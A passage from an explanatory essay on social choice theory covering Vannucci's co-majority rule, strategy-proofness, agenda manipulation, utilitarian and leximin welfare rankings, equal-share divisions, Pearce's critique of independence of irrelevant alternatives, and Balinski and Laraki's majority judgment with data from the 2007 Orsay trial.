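All three voters prefer x to y. But no group appears twice in the table, so no cut has a majority and all four options tie. Vannucci calls it a stalemate when an option ties with one that everybody likes less.

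The voters agree that x is better than y but disagree about which other options belong above the cut between them. With three options and an odd number of voters, this disagreement can't block a unanimous preference for x over y. Each voter supports the cut below x alone or the cut below x and z, so at least one of the two has a majority. With four options, there are four possible cuts that place x above y, and voters can split among them without giving any a majority. With k options, there are 2ᵏ⁻² such cuts.

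The rule still satisfies what Vannucci calls the basic Pareto principle, under which society ranks x at least as high as y if everyone does. When every voter prefers x to y, the rule can rank the two as tied, but it can never put y above x. An option that beats every other by majority vote is always in the top class, although it may share that class with other options.

Vannucci thinks stalemates are useful. He compares them to an "error message" that alerts the public to unusually severe conflict, such as a majority cycle. The three-voter example contains such a cycle, since majorities prefer x to b, b to c and c to x. The authorities could respond by giving people better access to information or by redistributing resources. They could also break the deadlock by taking votes in a carefully chosen order, but as an occasional repair rather than a normal part of politics.

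Every majority cycle triggers the alarm, because all the options in the cycle tie. If an adopted cut separated these options, some option below the cut would beat one above it, which is impossible when a majority has ranked the one above higher.

But some ties are false alarms, arising when nothing about the voters' opinions calls for public intervention. Suppose the third voter swaps b and c and now ranks b, x, y, c. The cycle disappears, and majority rule gives the ranking b, x, y, c. The three rankings even fit a single line, y–x–b–c, so Duncan Black's result applies. The co-majority rule puts b first and c last, but x and y still tie, although all three voters prefer x to y.

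The running election gives another false alarm if the two voters who rank C, A, B switch to C, B, A. The switch removes the cycle. Five voters now have B and C as their top two, so the co-majority rule ranks both above A, but it ties B with C even though seven of the nine voters prefer B to C.

If the group only has to choose a winner, officials can strike out any option that everyone ranks below another. They cannot fix the ranking in the same way, because putting x above y while both remain tied with b and c would break the transitivity that the rule is meant to keep. Settling a stalemate by choosing the order of votes is also unsatisfactory, because in a cycle whoever chooses the order also chooses the winner.

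### When lying cannot help

*Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2022) proves that no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking under this rule, given certain assumptions about voters' preferences. It assumes that voters care about the whole social ranking, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who care about the winner. It also assumes that each voter likes their own ranking best and never prefers a more distant ranking to one that lies between it and their own. This is single-peakedness again, applied to rankings instead of candidates.

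A ranking is between two others if it contains every cut they share and no cut that is missing from both. A voter can affect the result only by choosing which cuts to support, and an honest voter supports exactly the cuts in their own ranking. By lying, a voter can therefore remove from the social ranking only cuts they agree with, and add only cuts they disagree with. The honest result is between the voter's own ranking and the result of lying, so the voter never prefers the latter.

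When the number of voters is odd, Savaglio and Vannucci show that the co-majority rule is the only one that is strategy-proof in this sense, treats all voters alike, and always picks one of two rankings when every voter submits one or the other. This is a strong result, but it depends on the assumption about what voters want. Consider three voters with these rankings:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- D, A, B, C

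No two voters share a top group, so all four options tie. If the voter who ranks A, B, C, D submits B, A, C, D instead, two of the three voters have B first. B then ranks alone at the top and the other three options tie. A voter who likes B almost as much as A would prefer B for certain to a draw among four options that might produce D. Savaglio and Vannucci's assumption excludes such a voter, because the four-way tie lies between the voter's true ranking and the ranking with B on top.

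Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, describe strategy-proofness based on betweenness as a necessary but weak standard. They use a stronger one, under which no voter can bring the social ranking closer to their own by lying. They measure closeness by the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs on which two rankings differ. To include ties, we can count one point for each pair that society ties and two for each pair it reverses. In the example, the honest result ties all six pairs, so it is 6 points from the voter's true ranking. The lie leads to a result with one pair reversed and three tied, which is only 5 points away, so the co-majority rule fails the stronger standard.

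This also complicates Savaglio and Vannucci's description of the rule as a Condorcet–Kemeny median, the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. This description holds if distance is the number of cuts that appear in one ranking but not the other. In the running election, a complete tie then has a total distance of 18, and the ranking A, B, C has 20. The usual Kemeny rule measures distance by counting pairs, which gives the tie 27 and A, B, C 20, so it would choose A, B, C.

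Neither measure determines what voters should want. Athanasoglou and colleagues adapt an example in which a professor ranks three job candidates A, B, C, and the department considers the rankings B, A, C and A, C, B. Each differs from the professor's ranking on one pair, so they are equally good by the pair-counting measure. But if all three candidates are available, B gets the job under the first ranking and A gets it under the second. This gives the professor a good reason to prefer A, C, B that distance alone does not capture.

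### Who decides which options are admissible

The safety of the parallel procedure follows almost immediately from its definition. Officials compute one ranking from everyone's full ballots, regardless of the agenda, so removing options from the agenda cannot change it. Vannucci calls the proof straightforward, and it applies equally to the Borda count, which is otherwise very vulnerable to the nomination of similar candidates. In the earlier example, x overtook y once the party behind x nominated z. Under the parallel procedure, x leads if z is admissible from the start, even if z never reaches the agenda, and y leads otherwise. The party behind x therefore has to get z onto the admissible list instead of the agenda.

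The co-majority rule limits this kind of manipulation but does not prevent it. In the running example, A ranks above B by 6 to 3 if only A and B are admissible. A and B tie if C is also admissible, even when C never reaches the agenda. Adding an admissible option cannot put B above A, because most voters prefer A, but it can cancel A's lead and leave the choice to whoever breaks ties.

Vannucci leaves the admissible list to a separate procedure, possibly a democratic one, to avoid an infinite regress. That is reasonable in a model, since every decision has to begin from some list, but the theorem therefore protects only the step from the admissible list to the agenda. Savaglio and Vannucci say their approach takes the formation of the agenda for granted, and acknowledge that when the options are candidates, people can nearly always stand or withdraw for strategic reasons.

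*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) studies a setting in which whoever chooses the questions has much more freedom. In one example, the three members of a central bank's board vote on propositions about the economy. The first expects growth and believes that growth implies inflation, so expects inflation. The second expects growth but denies the implication, and the third accepts the implication but expects no growth. Neither the second nor the third expects inflation, so the board would reject that proposition by 2 to 1. The chair wants the opposite result and replaces the question with two others, whether there will be growth and whether growth implies inflation. Each passes by 2 to 1, and together they imply inflation.

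The board satisfied the equivalent of IIA, since it decided each proposition only by its members' opinions of that proposition, but the chair still reversed the board's view. Dietrich finds that full protection also requires respect for any consensus that the members' judgments imply, even on propositions outside the agenda. He proves that for almost all agendas, only dictatorial rules satisfy both requirements. This is consistent with Vannucci, who assumes that everyone gives an opinion on a fixed list before anything is left out. If the board had voted on all three propositions, the members would at least have seen that the board's answers were inconsistent.

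The protection requires voters to rank options that they may never have to choose between. With 20 admissible options and three on the agenda, a full ranking settles 190 pairwise comparisons, but the decision needs only three. Vannucci acknowledges this redundancy in his title. The extra comparisons also affect the result, because a voter who carelessly ranks an option with no chance of winning may withdraw support from a cut that would otherwise have a majority.

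A long list also makes the co-majority rule less decisive. The number of possible cuts that separate a pair of options rises from 4 with four options to 256 with ten, and a majority has to agree on exactly the same cut. The parallel procedure, however, works best when the admissible list is long enough to include everything anyone might propose.

The co-majority rule can be computed quickly. A voter ranking k options supports at most k − 1 cuts, and officials only have to tally those. With 1,000 voters and 20 options, that is at most 19,000 entries, which a computer can sort in well under a second. Vannucci warns that finding a median ranking can be NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but the result he cites concerns medians under the pair-counting distance, not the co-majority rule.

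The parallel procedure is most useful when a deadline closes the list of options and some then drop out for reasons outside anyone's control. Athanasoglou and colleagues mention university departments that have to rank job applicants without knowing who would accept an offer. A department can rank all the applicants once and keep the same order as some withdraw. It would still need another way to choose between applicants who tie under the co-majority rule.

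## Utilitarian, worst-off-first and equal-share rankings in welfare economics

All the rules discussed so far use only rankings. Arrow intended his theorem to cover judgments about policies and income distributions as well as elections, and for such judgments rankings can leave out what matters most. In an extreme example from Pearce, four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y to x. We then learn that x would give each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has a fatal illness and will be treated only under y. The children's rankings stay the same, but this information should change anyone's mind about which option is better. IIA does not cause this problem, because with only two options it excludes no information.

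In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) traced Arrow's result to a shortage of this kind of information. He argued that voting suits elections and committees but is a poor way to judge a society's welfare. People who do not vote still have interests, and ballots do not show who is badly off. If three people are dividing a cake and each wants as much as possible, any two can vote to take some of the third's slice, even if the third already has the least.

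Arrow's conditions rule out comparisons of utility between people. Sen points out that, together, they also prevent a rule from considering features of the options, such as how unequal incomes would be under each. His solution was to allow comparisons of utility. Other economists, including Marc Fleurbaey, still exclude them and instead use more information about the options and the shape of people's preferences.

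### Social welfare functionals and invariance

Sen replaced Arrow's social welfare function with a *social welfare functional*, whose input is a utility function for each person, with u(x, i) denoting the utility of person i in option x. These numbers are a planner's or observer's estimates, not grades that voters write on a ballot. The functional f turns every possible list of utility functions into one complete and transitive social ranking.

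If person 1 has a utility of 10 and person 2 has a utility of 4, person 1 is not necessarily better off. An *invariance condition* defines what the numbers mean by specifying which changes to them make no difference. If such changes turn one list of utility functions into another, f must return the same ranking for both. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compared several of these conditions.

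| Changes that make no difference | What the numbers still show |
|---|---|
| Applying any increasing function, which may differ from person to person | Each person's own ranking |
| Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, both of which may differ from person to person | Also how strong one of a person's preferences is compared with another |
| Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ from person to person | Also whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss |
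| Applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers | Each person's own ranking, and who is better off than whom |
| Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number and adding the same constant | All of the above |

The first row is Arrow's framework. The second adds strength of preference, but Sen proved in 1970 that this is not enough to escape the theorem.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

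Consider two people and two options.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

For a functional, IIA means that the social ranking of x and y depends only on the utilities people get from x and y. Suppose person 1 gets 10 from x and 6 from y. Under the second row's condition, we can subtract 6 from all of person 1's utilities and divide the results by 4, which turns 10 and 6 into 1 and 0. We can do the same for anyone who prefers x to y, whether the original gap was 4 or 4,000, so the two numbers show only which option the person prefers.

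The strength of a preference has meaning here only relative to the same person's other preferences. We could say that person 1 prefers x to y twice as strongly as y to some third option, but under IIA the third option cannot affect the comparison of x and y. The functional can therefore use only rankings, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

Without IIA, a rule can use strengths of preference. For example, it can rescale each person's numbers so that their best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0, and then add them up. Suppose a third option z gives person 1 a utility of 8. If z gives person 2 a utility of 2, x and y tie with one point each. If z gives person 2 a utility of 7, x still has one point but y falls to half a point. The ranking of x and y therefore depends on z, as it can under the Borda count. The rule also gives the distance between best and worst the same weight for everyone,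 which is itself a comparison between people.

### What the sum and leximin need to know

Utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of utilities, so it favours x. *Leximin* ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the utility of the second worst-off, and so on, so it favours y. Changes in the numbers affect the two rankings differently.

| Change | Sums for x and y | Higher sum | Lowest utilities in x and y | Leximin favours |
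|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11, 10 | x | 1, 4 | y |
| Triple person 2's numbers | 13, 18 | y | 3, 6 | y |
| Add 20 to person 2's numbers | 31, 30 | x | 10, 6 | x |
| Take the square root of every number | 4.2, 4.4 | y | 1, 2 | y |

The sum depends on whether a unit of utility means the same for both people, but not on where each person's scale begins. Leximin depends on who is worse off, whatever the size of the differences. Tripling person 2's numbers leaves leximin's choice unchanged only because person 2 is still worse off in x, and multiplying them by ten would reverse the choice.

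d’Aspremont and Gevers proved that these two rules are almost the only ones available. They required IIA, equal treatment of people, and strong Pareto, under which x ranks above y if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If gains are comparable but levels are not, as in the third row of the first table, utilitarianism is the only rule that qualifies.

The argument is short for two people. Suppose an option z gives person 1 a utility of 7 and person 2 a utility of 4, for a sum of 11, the same as x. We can subtract 7 from all of person 1's utilities and 1 from all of person 2's, since separate constants make no difference. Then x gives the two people 3 and 0, while z gives them 0 and 3. These are the same utilities with the names exchanged, so x and z tie. Since z is better than y for person 1 and equally good for person 2, z ranks above y, and therefore x does too.

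If levels are comparable but gains are not, as in the fourth row, the rule has to be leximin, given two further conditions. People who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not be the reverse of leximin, which puts the best-off first.

The example shows why no rule in between is possible. Its four utilities in ascending order are 1, 4, 6 and 10, and the ranking of x and y must stay the same if we replace these utilities with any other four ascending numbers. With 1, 98, 99 and 100, when we move from x to y, person 2 gains 97 and person 1 loses 1. With 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, person 2 gains 1 and person 1 loses 997. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. It cannot rank x and y as tied, because the tie would have to persist after a further gain for person 2, which would violate strong Pareto.

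Leximin meets all of Arrow's conditions because it gives priority to whoever is worst off rather than to a particular person. Anyone may be the worst off, and the worst-off person may differ from one option to another.

Both rules have drawbacks because of the information they lack. Utilitarianism ignores how unequally utility is distributed, and Sen notes that it gives less income to someone with a disability who gets less enjoyment from each pound. Leximin accepts any loss to the better-off for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Matthew Adler, in his book review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, prefers a compromise that shrinks high utilities before adding them, for instance by taking square roots. Taking square roots favours y in the example, but it would favour x if x gave person 1 a utility of 16 instead of 10. This rule needs even more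 information than the last row of the first table allows, because its ranking depends on where zero is set. If we add 20 to all four of the original utilities, the sum of the square roots favours x.

### Whether anyone can make the comparisons

Lionel Robbins, whose arguments persuaded many economists in the 1930s to give up comparing utilities, wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's reply that people could hardly understand others' feelings without comparing them with their own. Sen also argues that comparisons need not be exact. We can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without a precise scale for everyone's feelings.

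Sen calls this *partial comparability*. In the example, x has the higher sum as long as one of person 2's units is worth less than 4/3 of one of person 1's. Someone who is sure the figure is between 1/2 and 6/5 can therefore rank x above y, but someone who knows only that it is between 1 and 2 cannot rank them. Rough comparisons are enough for many decisions, but they may leave the ranking incomplete.

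Sen also replies that the numbers need not measure mental states. People who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want little, and their contentment would then hide how badly off they are. John Rawls proposed comparing people's *primary goods*, meaning resources such as income that are useful whatever one's aims. Sen prefers to compare their *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, because people differ in what they can achieve with the same resources.

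These replies answer Robbins by showing that comparisons make sense, but they are less useful to a finance minister. People who accept that comparisons make sense can still disagree about what to compare, and someone then has to combine their different measures. Adler, who favours comparing utilities and has proposed a way to do it, concedes that no method, including his own, is well established.

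### Samuelson's objection and the neutrality condition

Before Arrow, Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had proposed ranking social states with a function that respects unanimous preferences and otherwise expresses some ethical view. Arrow claimed in 1950 that his theorem ruled out such functions. Samuelson replied that a society has only one profile of preferences, so it doesn't matter how its ranking would compare with the rankings for other profiles.

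In 1976, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, published versions of the theorem for a single profile. Parks concluded that Bergson's function must either rely on comparisons of utility between people or be dictatorial. These theorems replace IIA with *neutrality*, which requires that if everyone ranks w against z the same way they rank x against y, society must do so too.

Samuelson attacked the neutrality condition with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose that person 1 has all 100 and that society prefers to move one to person 2. Both people want more chocolate, so under neutrality society must also prefer to give person 2 the last chocolate person 1 has when person 2 already has 99. Person 2 wins every conflict, however the chocolates are divided, and is therefore a dictator.

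In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) accept Samuelson's conclusion but not his argument. They say that the number of profiles was irrelevant, since Bergson's function was supposed to work for any society. The dispute was really about whether rankings for different profiles must be consistent with one another, as IIA requires. The first step of Arrow's proof, which extends a group's power from one pair of options to all pairs, likewise derives a form of neutrality. They also criticise Bergson and Samuelson for leaving the form of their function unspecified, which made it useless for policy. To specify it, they suggest a criterion published by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978, which is close to one Samuelson sketched.

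### Ranking divisions by equivalent shares

The criterion applies to divisions of goods. An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations of goods, or bundles, that a person finds equally good. The measure of how well someone is doing is the fraction of society's total goods that lies on the same indifference curve as their own bundle. Leximin then compares these fractions.

Suppose the total is ten units of each of two goods, written (10, 10). Person 1 holds (8, 2) and judges bundles by the product of the two amounts, here 16. The bundle (4, 4) has the same product, so person 1's equivalent share is 0.4. Person 2 holds (2, 8) and judges bundles by the sum of the two amounts, here 10. The bundle (5, 5) has the same sum, so person 2's equivalent share is 0.5.

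| Division | Person 1's bundle and share | Person 2's bundle and share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (8, 2), 0.40 | (2, 8), 0.50 |
| After person 2 gives up one unit of the second good | (8, 3), 0.49 | (2, 7), 0.45 |
| Equal split | (5, 5), 0.50 | (5, 5), 0.50 |

The original division uncontroversially ranks below the equal split, which is better for person 1 and equally good for person 2. The transfer is a harder case because person 1 gains and person 2 loses. The rule favours the transfer because it raises the lowest share from 0.40 to 0.45.

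The shares do not depend on any utility scale. We could square person 1's numbers or triple person 2's, and the same bundles would still be equally good. The rule therefore works with the information in the first row of the earlier table, but it violates IIA. Suppose the two people swap tastes while each keeps the same bundle. The transfer now changes person 1's share from 0.50 to 0.55 and person 2's from 0.40 to 0.37, so the rule rejects it. Person 1 still prefers the transfer and person 2 still opposes it, so IIA requires the same verdict as before the swap.

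The rule instead satisfies a weaker condition, under which the social ranking of two divisions stays the same if each person's indifference curves through their bundles in those divisions stay the same. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, investigated whether a ranking could use less information. They assumed that people care only about their own bundles, want more of every good and do not prefer extremes to mixtures. Even with these restrictions, IIA and weak Pareto together lead to a dictator.

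| What the ranking may use, besides how each person orders their two bundles | What is possible under weak Pareto |
|---|---|
| The rates at which each person would exchange small amounts of one good for another | Only a dictator |
| The parts of the indifference curves near the two bundles | No dictator, but people still cannot count equally |
| The parts within the total amounts of goods that the two divisions require | Only a dictator |
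| The point where each curve crosses a fixed line from zero | No dictator, and people count equally |

Economists normally use the exchange rates in the first row to judge whether a division is efficient. In the second row, one rule avoids a dictator by letting person 2 decide when both options would leave person 1 with almost nothing. Person 1 decides in every other case. Only the last row gives an acceptable result, and it needs just one point on each curve. In the example, the line runs through (4, 4) and (5, 5) to the total.

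### A use in taxation

Income tax raises the same problem. Suppose one person earns £20,000 by working 500 hours at £40 an hour and another earns it by working 2,000 hours at £10. The standard theory assumes that everyone has the same preferences about work and leisure. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, point out that without this assumption a utilitarian needs a common scale for people with different tastes, and economists have not agreed on one. They suggest using principles of fairness to choose the scale. For example, it could measure how well people are doing by the amount of money that, under some standard conditions, would leave them as satisfied as they are now, much as the equivalent share uses a standard bundle.

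Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Fair Income Tax*, apply this approach using two principles. The first is a weak form of the idea that moving resources from someone with more to someone with less is an improvement. The second forbids redistribution when everyone has the same earning ability, so nobody has to compensate others for preferring leisure. Together with efficiency, these principles imply that one tax schedule is better than another if its highest average tax rate on low incomes is lower.

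Suppose low incomes are those up to £15,000, and the government can afford either of two schedules. One pays £1,000 to people who earn £5,000 or £10,000 and nothing to people who earn £15,000. Its average tax rates are −20%, −10% and 0%. The other pays everyone in this range 10% of their earnings, so its rate is always −10%. The second schedule ranks higher under the test because its highest rate is −10% rather than 0%, even though it gives less to people who earn £5,000.

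This favours people who work long hours for low pay, which is the purpose of the second principle. But the tax office sees only earnings, and someone may earn £5,000 because they are ill or caring for a relative. If the model treats their short hours as a preference for leisure, they get less help than they should. Applying the two principles therefore requires deciding which differences between people count as tastes.

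### Objections to the equal-share ranking

The choice of reference bundle can change the result. Suppose the total in the earlier example were (10, 30), with the extra twenty units of the second good left unused. The equivalent shares for persons 1 and 2 would be 0.23 and 0.25 before the transfer, and 0.28 and 0.225 after it. The rule would now reject the transfer, although everyone's tastes and bundles are the same as in the earlier example.

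Adler finds this puzzling. A planner normally decides what is better and then looks at what is possible, but here the quantity of existing goods helps to define what is better. He adds that a government cannot in practice redistribute the whole stock, because of administrative costs and political resistance.

Adler reports that Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply in their book that a ranking that ignores the total may fail to choose an equal split even when no other division would be better for everyone. Adler answers that equal bundles do not necessarily make people with different preferences equally well off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's reply is still strong for dividing a fixed stock, such as an inheritance, because the heirs have an obvious claim to equal parts of it. It is weaker for a national economy, where the proportions of different goods change every year. A permanent reference bundle would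 avoid this, but somebody would have to choose it. Adler notes that, strictly speaking, only this version solves Arrow's problem, in which the ranking depends on preferences alone.

Adler also objects to the rule's absolute priority for the worst-off, which would allow one person's share to fall from 0.50 to 0.42 in order to raise another's from 0.40 to 0.41. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet were surprised that their approach leads to such priority, since it seems easy to give equality only limited weight. One of their theorems starts from much milder conditions: divisions that everyone finds equally good must tie, a transfer from richer to poorer between two people with the same tastes must not make things worse, and the ranking may use only the indifference curves people are on. These conditions already imply that, between people with the same tastes,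 any gain to the poorer outweighs any loss to the richer. The reason is similar to the one behind leximin, since a ranking based only on which curves people are on has no measure of how far apart the curves are.

This approach still compares people. If person 1 has a share of 0.4 and person 2 has a share of 0.5, person 1 is judged worse off. *Universal Social Orderings* (Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, 2009) proposes extending such rankings to compare living standards between countries. The approach does not compare feelings, which makes the comparison easier to carry out. But two people with the same tastes and bundles have the same equivalent share even if one of them is in constant pain. Sen's point that people differ in what they can do with the same goods applies here too.

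### Pearce's argument that there was never a paradox

Pearce argues that IIA is a mistake even if rankings are the only information available. He imagines a sympathetic observer who has to rank the options for a group. The observer wants to know what each option would be like for each person, but receives only a profile of rankings, which many different states of the world could explain. For each state s, the observer gives option a a value uₛ(a), which takes into account how likely the state is. The value of a given the profile ρ is then

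V(a | ρ) = Σ uₛ(a),

where the sum covers all the states consistent with ρ.

Because these values are numbers, they give a complete and transitive ranking for every profile. The ranking satisfies weak Pareto if the observer respects unanimous preferences in every state, and it has no dictator if the observer treats everyone alike. By Arrow's theorem, a ranking that meets all these conditions must violate IIA. A rational and impartial observer therefore has to use the information that IIA excludes, and Pearce restates the theorem accordingly: "If you insist on throwing away critical ordinal information, bad things will happen."

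Pearce reports an illustration by the economist Piotr Dworczak, based on the biblical story in which two women claim the same baby. King Solomon adds a third option, cutting the baby in half. If the first woman would rather give the baby up than see it killed, and the second would rather see it killed than give it up, the first gets the baby. If their attitudes are reversed, the second gets it. Each woman wants the baby for herself in both cases, so under IIA Solomon would have to give the same verdict in both.

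Pearce argues convincingly that rationality does not require IIA. But the argument does not determine which ranking a society should use, because two equally rational and sympathetic observers can assign different values uₛ(a) and so disagree about whose loss matters more. This is a smaller problem in welfare economics, where an adviser can state these judgments and others can dispute them, than in an election, where somebody would have to choose the observer.

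The argument also assumes that the observer learns people's true rankings. Solomon's method worked because the lying woman did not realise how he would use her answer. If she had, she too could have begged him to spare the child.

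## Majority judgment: grades instead of rankings

The utilities in welfare economics are a planner's estimates, but voters can also supply more than a ranking if asked. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proposed a rule called majority judgment, under which voters grade candidates in words. Balinski and Laraki tried it in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, during the 2007 French presidential election. The ballot began "I judge, in conscience, that this candidate would be" and offered six grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject.

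### Medians and ties

A candidate's result is their median grade, the middle one when their grades are lined up from best to worst. With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts. The tie-break between candidates with the same median uses p, the number of a candidate's grades above the median, and q, the number below it.

- If p is larger than q, the candidate gets a plus. Otherwise the candidate gets a minus.
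- A plus beats a minus.
- Between two candidates with a plus, the larger p wins. Between two with a minus, the smaller q wins.

This shortcut is nearly always enough in a large election. The full rule removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ. Two candidates remain tied only if they have identical sets of grades.

Suppose the voters in the running election grade the candidates like this.

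| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (A, B, C) | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 3 (B, C, A) | Poor | Excellent | Good |
| 2 (C, A, B) | Good | Poor | Excellent |
| Median | Good | Good | Good |
| Grades above and below the median | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

A and B get a plus and C gets a minus. A has more grades above Good than B does, so the social ranking is A, B, C.

Suppose the four voters in the first row raise B to Very Good. Their ranking is still A, B, C, but B's median rises to Very Good and B wins. If the three voters in the second row instead raise C to Very Good, C wins. Any of the three candidates can therefore win with the same rankings.

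Majority judgment can also reject a candidate who would beat every other by majority vote. In one of the Orsay precincts, the ballots implied that the centrist François Bayrou would beat every other candidate, including the Socialist Ségolène Royal by 53.5% to 46.5%. Royal won under majority judgment because both had a median grade of Good with a plus, and slightly more voters graded her above Good than him.

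Score voting instead adds up numerical grades. If the grades in the table count from 5 points for Excellent down to 0 for Reject, A and B tie on 29, but if Excellent counts 6, A wins by 33 to 32. Approval voting lets voters tick as many candidates as they like and elects the one with the most ticks. B wins if voters tick everyone they grade Good or better, but A wins if they tick only candidates they grade Excellent. The median depends only on the order of the grades, not on how many points each is worth.

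### Why Arrow's theorem does not apply

Let gᵢ(x) be the grade that voter i gives x. The median grade of x is

M(x) = median of g₁(x), …, gₙ(x),

and the formula contains no other candidate's grades. The tie rule also uses only the grades of the candidates it compares. If B withdraws from the election in the table and the other grades stay the same, A still finishes ahead of C. The social ranking is always complete and transitive, there is no dictator, and if every voter grades x above y, x ranks above y.

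This does not contradict Arrow, because his theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he overlooked the possibility of graded ballots. Majority judgment violates his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), since raising B from Good to Very Good reversed the social order of A and B although no voter changed their order of the two. It satisfies a weaker version, under which the social order of two candidates depends only on their grades. Arrow's proof needs the stronger version. Under the weaker one, if a group gets its way on a pair of candidates in one profile, it is guaranteed to do so only in other profiles where each voter gives the pair the same grades as in the first.

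The idea that a comparison of two competitors should depend only on their own performances is older than Arrow's theorem. The mathematician Edward Huntington called it the "postulate of relevancy" in a 1938 note on scoring competing teams, which Arrow cited. Suppose two teams of three run a race, the runners finish in the order X, Y, X, Y, Y, X, and the team with the lowest sum of places wins. X wins by 10 to 11. If a third team's three runners had finished just ahead of the last X runner, X's total would have been 13 and Y would have won. Adding up running times instead of places avoids this, because a runner's time does not depend on who else is in the race. Majority judgment avoids it only if the grades voters give a candidate do not depend on who else is standing.

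### Whether voters grade against the field

Voters may instead grade candidates partly by comparing them with the others in the race. Suppose B withdraws and the three voters who graded B Excellent and C Good now raise C to Very Good, because C is the best candidate left. C's median becomes Very Good and C beats A, so B was a spoiler. In the extreme case, every voter gives Excellent, Good and Poor to their first, second and third choices, whoever the candidates are. The grades then contain only the ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies in full.

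Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, found signs of this behaviour in trials of other ballots. In 2002, 2,587 voters cast valid approval ballots in an election with sixteen candidates and approved an average of 3.15, or 19.7%. In a 2007 trial in other towns, 2,836 people approved an average of 2.33 of twelve candidates, or 19.4%. Balinski and Laraki think it unlikely that a fifth of the candidates deserve approval in every election, so they infer that voters were comparing candidates with one another. The 2007 participants also gave each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points. On average, they gave two points to 1.68 candidates, close to the average of 1.64 who shared a voter's highest grade in Orsay. This suggests that they used the top score for the candidates they thought best of those running.

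Balinski and Laraki blame the ballots, which did not say what a tick or a two meant, and expect grades expressed in words to work better. A French poll from March 2007 partly supports them, because the wording of the question changed both the level of support and the order of two candidates, Bayrou and Royal. When asked whether each candidate would be a good president, 60% of respondents said yes for Bayrou and 49% for Royal. When asked whether they wished each candidate to win, 33% said yes for Bayrou and 36% for Royal.

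But the Orsay trial does not test whether verbal grades stay fixed when the list of candidates changes, because each voter graded one list once. In a direct test, some voters would grade all twelve candidates and others, chosen at random, would grade only four. If both groups gave those four the same grades, a rival's withdrawal would probably not matter much.

### Whether "Good" means the same to everyone

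Majority judgment also compares one voter's grades with another's. When the four voters raised B from Good to Very Good, B won. But those four may be grading more generously, so that their "Very Good" means what the other five mean by "Good". Correcting for this would make A the winner again.

Balinski and Laraki recognise the problem and prove a version of Arrow's theorem about it. If only the order of each voter's own grades has meaning, then stretching or shifting one voter's scale must not affect which of two sets of grades gives the better result. No rule can satisfy this requirement and also meet their basic conditions, which include treating voters alike and returning any grade that all voters agree on.

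Balinski and Laraki insist that a grade measures a candidate's merit, not the voter's satisfaction. A judge can give a high grade to a wine they dislike. This distinguishes majority judgment from the utility comparisons of welfare economics, but it still requires comparing different people's standards. Finding the median, like applying leximin, requires knowing whose level is higher but not by how much.

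A strict voter can even change the result without preferring any candidate. If a tenth voter joins the election in the table and grades all three candidates Reject, A and B still have a median of Good, but both now get a minus. A has four grades below Good and B has three, so B wins. Balinski and Laraki count it as an advantage that every ballot can matter, including one that gives all the candidates the same grade, but it is hard to see why a voter with no preference between A and B should decide between them.

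The evidence for a shared language comes from the Orsay trial. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially in three precincts, 1,752 took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Balinski and Laraki compared how often voters in each precinct used each grade.

| Average number per ballot | 1st precinct (559 ballots) | 6th precinct (601) | 12th precinct (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
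| Very Good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceptable | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Reject | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The averages were very similar across precincts and across random samples of 50 or 100 ballots. Balinski and Laraki conclude that voters shared a language, but the similarity is weak evidence for that. If half the voters in every precinct were generous and half were strict, the averages would match just as well. Random samples from one set of ballots will also resemble each other however voters understood the words.

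They also used the grades to predict the runoff between Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy in the same precincts. The prediction gave Royal 52.3%, and she got 51.3%. This is good evidence that people graded sincerely, but it tests only whether each voter gave a higher grade to the candidate they preferred, so it can't distinguish generous graders from strict ones. A better test would have everyone grade the same few fictional politicians, so that different grades would reveal different standards.

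### Exaggeration

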